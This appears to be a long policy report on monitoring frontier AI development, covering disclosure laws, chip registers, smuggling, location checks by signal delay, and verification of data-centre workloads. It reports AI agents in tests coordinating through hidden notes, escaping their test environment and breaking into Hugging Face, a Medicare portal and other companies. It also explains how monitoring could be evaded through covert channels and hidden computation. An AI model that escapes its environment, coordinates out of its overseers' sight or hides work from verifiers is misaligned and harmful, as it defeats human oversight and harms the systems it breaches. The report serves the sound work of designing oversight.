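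Trump also signed an executive order that day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Bello notes that the definition is otherwise unchanged. She worries that if every AI system is called superintelligent, governments will lose a word for the point at which they would want closer checks.

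### China's register of public services

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must assess the chatbot's security and file details with the internet regulator. The regulator is mainly interested in what the service tells its users, and it publishes lists of the services it has registered. Foreign analysts can use the lists as a guide to which companies have products on the market, but the lists don't include the compute behind a model or where its developer trained it.

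The first draft of the 2023 rules also covered unreleased systems, but the final version exempted them, as Bello notes. A company or research institute that develops a model without offering it to the mainland public has nothing to file.

### Internal models and small training runs

Companies use their newest models internally first, often for AI research. In a September paper that Bello cites, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors warn that, as a result, AI could take over AI research "without external visibility". The EU's notification duty applies to companies that put a model on the market. The preamble to the AI Act excludes a model used purely for internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A company must therefore notify the Commission early if it plans to sell its model, but may never have to if it intends to keep the model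 for research.

California is a partial exception. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The developers write these summaries themselves, and the summaries are confidential.

Outsiders have sometimes learned of an internal model from its output. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by what it called "an internal frontier model". Readers could infer that OpenAI had a strong unreleased model, but not when the model finished training or what else the company was using it for.

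Smaller training runs are another gap in what outsiders can see. California's law requires no release report for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, though the EU's lower threshold would cover those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

The revenue tests leave out a different group of developers. A well-funded startup with nothing on sale, or a state-owned laboratory, could train an enormous model while its revenue stayed far below $500 million. California would still expect it to report accidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

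### Incidents that surfaced late

Every deadline in the table depends on the developer knowing that something has gone wrong, and in the summer of 2026 developers often didn't know. According to OpenAI's security researchers, as relayed by Nolan, agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository in early May. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared work on breaking into systems. The agents later escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

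Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own agent was responsible and that the company had deliberately left safeguards off during the test. The public thus first heard of the intrusion from the victim, more than two months after the agents began to coordinate.

Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A week later Meta became the third company to report such a case. These accidents happened in the companies' own tests, which were logged, and someone had reason to read the logs.

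An OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A legal deadline might not have helped much. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it does not speed up discovery. A breach with minor effects probably would not meet the state's definition of an incident. If OpenAI had filed a report, it would have gone to an emergency office in Sacramento, which has no duty to tell the Australian government. To hear about such cases in time, a watchdog agency would need a broader definition of an incident and an arrangement for passing reports to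 the affected country. It would also need reports from victims like Hugging Face to find incidents that developers miss.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Published safety reports are the other main source for outsiders. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared one such report with material that the public did not see. In that report, Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, examines the argument for that conclusion.

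METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The conclusion may stop being true as models improve, and the same methods might not show the change, so the next report may not be a reliable warning.

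Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An agency that relied on the published report would have trusted the monitoring too much, even though the main conclusion was probably correct. This is one review of one company, which had chosen to let outsiders look. Companies that publish less could be better or worse, but outsiders don't have the material to judge.

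### Military and intelligence projects

Disclosure laws mostly do not cover defence work. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public keeps its duties for that model even if an army also buys it. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. In China, a laboratory that trains a model only for the armed forces has nothing to file because it offers no public service. The Council of Europe's convention on AI excludes national defence altogether.

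Much of what outsiders know about military AI comes from paperwork, such as procurement requests. Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have analysed thousands of AI-related requests from China's People's Liberation Army. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, they report requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate documents and analyse flight paths, while another wanted one to help control groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province asked for a cybersecurity training range that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack".

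The documents sometimes specify chips. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, which American rules bar from export to China. At 40% utilization, sixteen H100s would take about 500 years to complete a frontier training run of 10^26 FLOP. In July 2024 another unit asked to rent computing time on Nvidia chips from a supplier, so a count of the chips the army buys would miss some of those it uses.

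A request in a public tender does not prove that the supplier delivered, and an army can leave its most sensitive purchases out of public tenders. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess how many American chips the PLA uses. They also say that, to their knowledge, China's most capable models come from commercial laboratories rather than the government. If that is right, a watchdog agency should look for a Chinese state project first in those laboratories' data centres.

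Budgets are less informative. The US government publishes one total for its national intelligence programme and doesn't break out spending on AI. Even when a programme is public, it is hard to estimate its compute from its budget. According to Lau and colleagues, federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a civilian effort to use AI in science, and chosen 278 projects. At about $31,000 a chip, $5 billion would buy 160,000 H100s. But the money also pays for biomedical research, work on the power grid and much else, so the number of chips bought could be a small fraction of that.

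Official statements mostly reveal what a government intends. According to Mintz's summary, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs American military and intelligence agencies to quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers and to build high-security computing facilities that can run future AI systems at scale. A foreign government can learn from this that such sites are planned, but not where they will be or how large. The House of Representatives has also passed a defence bill that would create a programme for reporting AI incidents across the Pentagon. Even if the bill becomes law, the reports would stay inside the department unless another rule required it to share them.

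### The case for mandatory reporting

Some American politicians want to replace the voluntary arrangements with legal duties. Senator Josh Hawley supported the June order but told Roll Call (2026) that he "would go farther" and make reporting and monitoring mandatory, and several bills in Congress would do so in different ways. The main benefit for a watchdog agency would be that a company reporting nothing to the US government would either have no relevant project or be breaking the law, whereas today it may simply have chosen not to take part.

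Cost is a weak objection to a short report, because a developer has to pay for its chips and so already knows how many a run will use and when it will start. Audits cost more, but a $1 million audit would cost a company at the $500 million revenue limit 0.2% of its yearly revenue.

The worry about trade secrets has more merit, because rivals can judge how efficient a developer's methods are by comparing a model's training compute with its test results. Confidential filing addresses most of this, provided the regulator can keep the files safe. The rules themselves don't have to be secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said of the August framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Tech Policy Press suggests that the US government could keep its hacking tests classified and still publish a compute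 or capability threshold, so that developers know whether they are under review.

Whether reporting rules favour large companies depends on their design. Nolan found that smaller and open-source developers worried that customers would prefer government-reviewed models, while their own models could not get a review. A simple duty to report avoids this problem because it doesn't involve government approval. The revenue limits in the state laws also spare small companies the expense of reporting, but they exempt a startup that has plenty of chips and no sales. A threshold based on compute alone would cover that startup, though it would also impose some expense on a few small developers.

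Critics of government control also fear that officials will use a checkpoint before release against companies they dislike. The James Madison Institute argues that any such checkpoint "will inevitably become a tool of political power", and the Center for American Progress, which wants Congress to regulate frontier AI, shares the concern about the present administration. This is a serious argument against letting officials approve each release in secret, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to report what they are training and where, because a company can file its report and carry on. Congress would still have to pass a reporting requirement. The June order created no duty to report, and Just Security argues that a president could not impose mandatory approval of models without statutory authority.

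## Counting AI chips from factory to data centre

A legal duty to report would give a watchdog agency a list of chips, but only of those that owners admitted to having. To judge whether the list is complete, the agency needs a second count that doesn't depend on the owners. It can start one at the factories, because a chip that an inspector has counted on the production line must still be somewhere afterwards. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts for uranium and plutonium, and call the difference at the end "material unaccounted for". For chips the calculation would be:

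unaccounted for = declared old stock + new output − chips found in data centres − chips in storage or transit − chips confirmed destroyed

Under Koopmanschap and Barten's proposal for new chips, the agency would follow each one from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, refuse transfers to anywhere else, and halt production at any factory it can't track. They expect this to succeed at present because so few companies can make the chips and a secret factory would be too large and complex to build.

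### Counting at the factories

An AI chip starts as a circuit printed on a 12-inch silicon wafer. The factory cuts each wafer into dozens of usable pieces, called dies. A packaging plant joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and an assembler builds the finished chips into servers. The quantities in the table are estimates from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data.

| Stage | Main firms | What an inspector would count | Scale in late 2025 |
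|---|---|---|---|
| Printing machines | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type | Machines delivered, and to which factories | – |
| Wafers | TSMC, about 90% of advanced capacity | Finished wafers, by design and customer | About 980,000 a quarter at TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks shipped, by buyer | $11 billion a quarter |
| Packaging | TSMC, with no rival of similar size | Dies and memory going in, chips and scrap coming out | 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month |
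| Servers | Supermicro, Dell, Asus and others | Serial numbers in and out | – |

Packaging is the best of these places to count AI chips, because nearly every high-end one goes through TSMC's main packaging process, CoWoS. Wafer counts are less useful because TSMC prints phone processors on the same kinds of wafer. Memory deliveries provide a cross-check. At 80 gigabytes each, 10,000 H100s use 800,000 gigabytes of memory. If the memory makers had delivered a million gigabytes for that batch, TSMC would have to explain the other 200,000.

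Counts of wafers made and chips sold will never match on a given day. Epoch AI assumes that a die leaves the factory about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and enters packaging about eight weeks before the sale. Finished chips can also sit in warehouses. Nvidia reportedly had some 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably to sell to China once the US government allowed it. An inspector who compared one quarter's wafers with the same quarter's sales would therefore find a large discrepancy even if no chips had been hidden.

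Scrap is harder to deal with, because a dishonest plant could write off good chips as defective. Every plant has some real rejects, since a packaging failure can ruin the dies and memory already attached. The inspector would have to see the rejects destroyed. Even a small loss matters at current volumes. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. If 1% went missing, whoever had them could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months.

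A factory can also count its chips correctly but record the wrong customer. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Inspectors would therefore need to know who ordered each design as well as how many chips TSMC made. Huawei also has chips made in China, mainly by SMIC, so a count would be incomplete unless the Chinese government let inspectors into those factories too.

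After testing, the manufacturer would enter each chip in a register under a serial number. The seller would report every shipment and the buyer would confirm receipt, until someone recorded the building and rack where the chip ended up. Two parties would then have to lie to hide a diversion. Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips declared at a site instead of reading every serial number. If 1% of the declared chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, even at a very large site.

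### What today's figures add up to

Nobody runs such a register, but public estimates give a rough idea of how the balance would look. Epoch AI uses company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories to estimate how many AI chips the main designers have sold and who bought them. Its total for early 2026 was 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

| Owner | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
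| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese companies, through legal channels | 1.12 |
| Everyone else | 3.36 |

The first row is 71% of the total, the share given in Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The figures for CoreWeave and xAI come from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data, and the last two rows come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The first three rows add up to the 15.7 million units that Epoch AI could trace to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but there are fewer physical chips than units.

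The 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the last row are a very loose upper limit on what somebody might be hiding. Most of them probably belong to dozens of smaller cloud companies, some of which are building national AI projects in countries such as Canada and France. Tesla alone has reported 120,000. But a covert project could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days with 1% of the 3.36 million, or about 33,600 H100-equivalents.

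It isn't a strict limit either. Most of the sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which covers only five chip designers and doesn't subtract retired chips. If the total were 10% too low, it would leave out another 2 million H100-equivalents. A company in the first three rows could also hide some of its own chips. An agency with access to factory and delivery records could remove much of the error in the total, but it would still have to check what the owners had done with their chips.

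Epoch AI's ownership figures don't show where chips are, and an owner such as Google has data centres on several continents. A separate Epoch AI catalogue tracks location using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Koopmanschap and Barten say it covers 15% of the 20.2 million, but that percentage is older than the total. The 15% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which in November 2025 counted about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites, out of roughly 15 million worldwide.

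By the end of March 2026 the catalogue covered 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 26%, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a later Epoch AI analysis. At least 10.5 million therefore had a known owner but no known address. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the catalogue puts coverage on 3 December at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage rose so fast largely because Epoch AI searched harder, which suggests that many of the missing sites aren't secret. The catalogue is weighted towards large sites, and Epoch AI warns that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of compute. A site just under that size could hold nearly 100,000 H100s.

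Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or on their way to a data centre. Epoch AI's smuggling model allows for the possibility that none was diverted. With a register, an inspector could have asked for the serial numbers of those 50,000 chips.

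### Smuggling as a test

American export controls are the best available test of what happens without a system for counting chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send its most powerful AI chips to China, and it has usually refused. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China obtained another 1.12 million legally, so the illegal chips would make up a little over a third of its compute.

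The estimate combines two kinds of evidence, one of which concerns chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI collected indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. It lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, arriving at about 530,000.

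The other kind concerns the black market inside China, where reporters have interviewed dealers and seen contracts. Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of dealers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which brought the estimate to about 700,000 chips. The combined estimate is a weighted average of the two simulations.

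The closeness of the two results is only partly reassuring, because several cases appear in both sets of evidence. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for about 90% of the alleged diversions. The weakest number is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. Before any other adjustment, 282,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of 2.8 million if 10% of smuggling is discovered, and about 350,000 if 80% is.

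China's total is uncertain as well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports a supply-based estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. A second estimate, based on demand, is 2.8 million, but it would be 1.9 million or 5.6 million under different assumptions about how heavily the chips are used. The smuggled chips would be about a quarter of the 2.7 million.

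The largest prosecution concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to an intermediary that passed many of them on to China. According to the indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and the intermediary "did not have the capacity to store or use" what it was buying. An inspector who had asked to see the servers installed would presumably have noticed this. The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the intermediary, but the public learned of the case only much later. A court has yet to rule on the allegations.

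The evidence is firmer in a smaller case, against a company called Hao Global, because there was a plea deal. Epoch AI concludes from it that 1,776 H100s reached China. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take four and a half years on that many chips.

Some purchases are so small that customs officers could hardly be expected to catch them. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 in which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, often as part of much larger equipment orders. Such purchases matter to a monitor only if someone later brings many of the chips together.

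### Locating a chip by signal delay

Smugglers usually declare that chips are going to a permitted country, often in Southeast Asia, and then reship them to China, according to *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, a company that sells location-checking technology. One way to catch smugglers is to measure how quickly a chip responds to a message.

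A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends the result back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and they have to go both ways, so:

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

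If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It can't be in mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore at the closest point.

The method is less precise than the formula suggests. Cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay, so a chip may be much closer than the limit. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area, but the method is still better at identifying a chip's country than its building. It works badly near borders. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so the agency could be sure a chip hadn't crossed the border only if its reply reached a server in Hanoi within 1.5 milliseconds. A compliant data centre on the far side of the city might miss that limit because of slow equipment, and the agency would have to send someone to look.

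A cheater can delay a signal but can't speed it up, so if a computer in Singapore forwards the question to a chip in Shenzhen, the extra travel time reveals that the chip is elsewhere. Replaying an old answer doesn't work either, because the random number changes each time. But if someone extracts the secret key, a cheap computer in Singapore can answer in the chip's place while the chip works in Shenzhen. The method therefore depends on hardware from which even a well-equipped laboratory can't extract the key, and on the manufacturer never certifying a false key. The chip could also use its key to sign reports of what it is computing.

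A chip's failure to respond proves little by itself. The chip may be broken, switched off, on an isolated network or in a smuggler's warehouse, so the agency needs the right to ask which. It also has to repeat the test, since an owner can move a chip the day after it passes.

### American law and Nvidia's tools

No American law yet requires location checks. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require them within 180 days on advanced chips for export. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up in the wrong place or someone had tampered with it, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a Supermicro co-founder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

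By July its supporters planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China (*Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, names all three). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to let three export-control bills join the defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval its backers needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the prospects are good, but the measures are not yet law.

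The bill might do less than its supporters hope. As drafted, it accepts site inspections, company statements or signal-delay checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Company statements are the easiest of these to falsify. The bill also can't be read as requiring a kill switch, a point Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses in defending it, so a smuggled chip that stopped responding to checks could go on working. Because the bill concerns exports, it would give a watchdog agency no information about chips that never leave the United States.

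The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

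Nvidia already has monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, and the magazine asked in October about using it to track chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Software that owners choose to install can help an honest company keep track of its chips, but a smuggler would not install it. A watchdog agency would therefore need the check to be compulsory and part of the chip's built-in software.

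### Chips made before the register

Even a good register would have to account for millions of chips that existed before it began. Their owners would have to declare them, and the agency could compare the declarations with manufacturers' past sales records. That comparison is weakest for chips that have changed hands several times. One contract C4ADS found was for four A100s, which have needed an export licence for China since October 2022. The chips could have entered the country legally before then or illegally afterwards, and it is hard to tell which without serial-number records.

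Chips made before the register begins will provide a shrinking share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, these older chips would provide 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. But hidden chips would remain usable until they wore out, which takes several years. If owners concealed only 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, they would have about 200,000, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. A government that expected a treaty could also buy extra chips before the start date.

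Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking of new chips works, the agency has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. This is a strong reason to start registering chips before there is a treaty, because every quarter of delay adds to the stock that inspectors would have to find.

### Chips rented through the cloud

A complete register would still not show who was using the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, including for training runs, from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. American rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips abroad when Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate in April 2026, though the Commerce Department tightened them in November.

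The usual remedy is to make cloud companies check their customers' identities, as banks do. Under the checks described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the cloud company would find out who really owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. The company can then follow the customer's activity through billing records, which already contain the type of chip, the hours used and how the chips were connected. There is some precedent for this, as President Biden's 2023 order required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers.

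A customer can evade these checks by splitting its work among several cloud companies. Ansari discusses a proposal by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, under which each company totals a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. If the warning came at a quarter of that, a customer could rent all 70 million hours, 14 million from each of five companies, without triggering it.

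To catch this, the cloud companies would have to report their customers' totals to a common body, which would also need to know when five customers with different names had the same owner. The run would also cost $140 million, at about $2 an hour for an H100, and a newly founded company with no products would have trouble explaining where it got that money. None of this helps with a cloud company that is part of the deception, or with a government that trains models on its own chips.

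## Checking what declared data centres are doing

A government could register every chip it owns and still lie about what the chips compute. To catch the lie, the verifier needs evidence that the operator can't forge and that doesn't expose model weights or customers' private data.

Most proposals combine two checks. The verifier reruns a sample of the declared jobs to confirm that they produced the results on record. It also estimates how much work the chips did in total, to find out whether the declared jobs account for all of it.

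### Recording traffic without reading it

The most detailed plan for the first check comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, an undated working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It relies on network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use them. The check has six steps:

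1. The operator isolates a group of AI servers so that data can enter and leave only through a few monitored cables. A group that serves customers can be as small as a few hundred chips, but one that trains a large model may have to include the whole cluster.
2. A tap on each cable copies the traffic and computes hashes of it. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data.
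3. The tap signs the hashes and sends them to the verifier. The operator keeps the data itself, with a log of which job each stretch of traffic belonged to.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the matching data into a secured cluster inside the same data centre.
5. The secured cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, reruns the job on the declared model and compares the new result with the recorded one.
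6. Only a short verdict leaves the secured cluster.

The operator may suspect that the tap is a spying device, so a glass splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator computes the same hashes from its own records and confirms that the tap sent nothing else. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive.

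The verifier worries instead that the operator will hide messages in ordinary traffic. Each packet of internet data carries technical labels, and the sender can choose some of their values freely. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that replaces those values with random numbers the two sides generate together. The device also evens out the timing of packets, because the timing could carry a message too.

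The secured cluster needs at least three separate computers, because the operator, the verifier and a third party each need one they trust. These computers all receive the same data, and the cluster releases a verdict only if they agree. Fast AI chips rerun the job but never receive the recorded answer, so a compromised chip can't simply repeat it.

An operator that can't produce the data behind a hash fails the check outright. If a rerun gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. They also have to investigate if the three computers disagree. A dishonest verifier could cause such disagreements on purpose, and each would reveal one bit of information, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how many to tolerate.

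### How many jobs to rerun

The number of reruns depends on how small a share of false records the verifier wants to detect:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number of records checked)

If 0.1% of a site's records are false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of catching at least one false one. As with sampling chips to check a count, that chance is the same whatever the size of the site. In one of Cankaya's examples, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% would be 17 million requests, or roughly the work of 200 chips.

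Random checks are much worse at finding rare violations. If the operator used an approved model for a forbidden purpose 1,000 times a day, a verifier rerunning 3,200 requests a day would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of picking one of the forbidden requests. Cankaya considers this kind of misuse the hardest violation to detect because the model and the hardware are both legitimate.

The verifier can also sample only the data that crossed the cables. Cankaya and colleagues note that their taps don't directly prevent hidden work inside the site, but make it hard to get the results out. An operator might try to send them out another way, such as by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks a verifier could keep such leaks below the kilobit-per-second range but not stop them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years, while a page of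 text would take about 24 seconds. A covertly trained model would therefore have to stay inside, but someone outside might still be able to use it.

### Why two honest runs can differ

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

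AI chips split long sums into many parts, and how they do so depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests in progress. Different splits give slightly different rounding errors. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and when two candidates for the next piece are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one it picks. Everything it writes afterwards may then be different.

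Comparing hashes of the results would make honest operators look guilty, because rerunning the same computation can produce slightly different numbers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a system for customers who want to check an AI provider's work. It uses hashes to check the recorded data, but accepts results within a numerical tolerance that depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The same method works for training, because a verifier can rerun a short stretch between two saved states without repeating the whole run.

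If a check tolerates small deviations, a dishonest operator could hide information in them. Cankaya describes two ways to limit this. One is a statistical test called DiFR, which can tell whether the operator ran the declared model or, for example, a less precise copy of it. The other is to reproduce the original rounding exactly, which requires the operator to record the type of chip, the model weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding of a small model, Qwen3 4B, but the program is a proof of concept, and nobody has made it efficient yet.

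Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the secured cluster. They let an operator prove that a computation gave a certain result without showing anyone the data. One such system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single A100 to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that at that speed, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the records were false. But these proofs use whole numbers, and the problem of reproducing an AI chip's rounding inside one is still unsolved.

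### Compute accounting

Reruns can confirm the declared work, but they can't rule out other work on the same chips. For that, the verifier needs a balance:

unexplained work = work the chips could have done − declared work that the reruns confirmed

Suppose a verifier assumes that a site's 100,000 H100s run at 40% of full speed, which would allow about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. If the reruns confirm jobs that needed all of it, no computing appears to be unaccounted for. But if the chips really ran at 42%, the site did 5% more work than the verifier assumed, so this measurement error leaves the equivalent of 5,000 chips unexplained.

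How much this matters depends on the rule being enforced. Five thousand H100s would need 580 days for a training run of 10^26 FLOP and 58 days for one of 10^25, but only about six days for one of 10^24, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. They would also use up the whole allowance for known chips in the buffer Baker and colleagues suggest. At a site with a million chips, the same 5% error would leave 50,000 unexplained.

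A verifier could estimate the total number of operations from the site's electricity use, measured with a tamper-proof meter on the supply cable. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy per operation on Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip. A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. An 8-bit operation used as little as 0.51 picojoules.

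The meter can't tell the verifier whether the declared work was cheap or expensive. If it was cheap, each operation left 1.09 picojoules that the verifier would have put down to honest work, enough for about two hidden operations. Time is the other constraint, because a chip that is busy with declared work can't do anything else. If declared work fills a share h of the chip's capacity, the hidden work, as a share of that capacity, can't exceed the smaller of these two amounts:

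energy limit = 2.13 × h + 0.26

time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

The 0.26 reflects uncertainty about how much power the chip uses for things other than calculation. The 2 is there because the hidden operations are 8-bit, which run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The two limits meet when declared work fills 42% of the capacity. Hidden work could then reach 116%, which is more than 100% because capacity is counted in 16-bit operations.

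That is a theoretical worst case. When Kimpson and colleagues ran an honest job and a cheating one that drew the same energy, they hid at most 41%. The verifier can lower the theoretical limit by learning more about the site. The last column of the table applies the single-chip figures to a site with 100,000 chips. It is only a rough guide, because the researchers haven't extended their method to many chips.

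| What the verifier knows | Most hidden work, as share of capacity | At a 100,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use, and the precision of the declared work | 116% | 116,000 chips |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 34% | 34,000 chips |
| Also that hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as the AI work the researchers measured | 7.1% | 7,100 chips |
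| Also that the chips were never cold and idle | 5.9% | 5,900 chips |

Even the best limit in the table is slightly worse than the 5% in the example, and a verifier can't achieve it today. Every row after the first requires knowing the chip's clock speed, which a power meter doesn't record. Without the clock speed, Kimpson and colleagues estimate that rerunning the declared work would only lower the limit to about 100%. They suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick it up. If the verifier could also measure the chip's overhead power directly, the limit would fall to about 3%.

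Cankaya proposes another check that doesn't depend on energy. The verifier fills the servers' memory with random data, then demands that the operator immediately return randomly chosen pieces of it. An operator that kept a hidden model there would not have room for all the random data. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours, so the operator would lose some time on each check.

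### Telling training from inference by power

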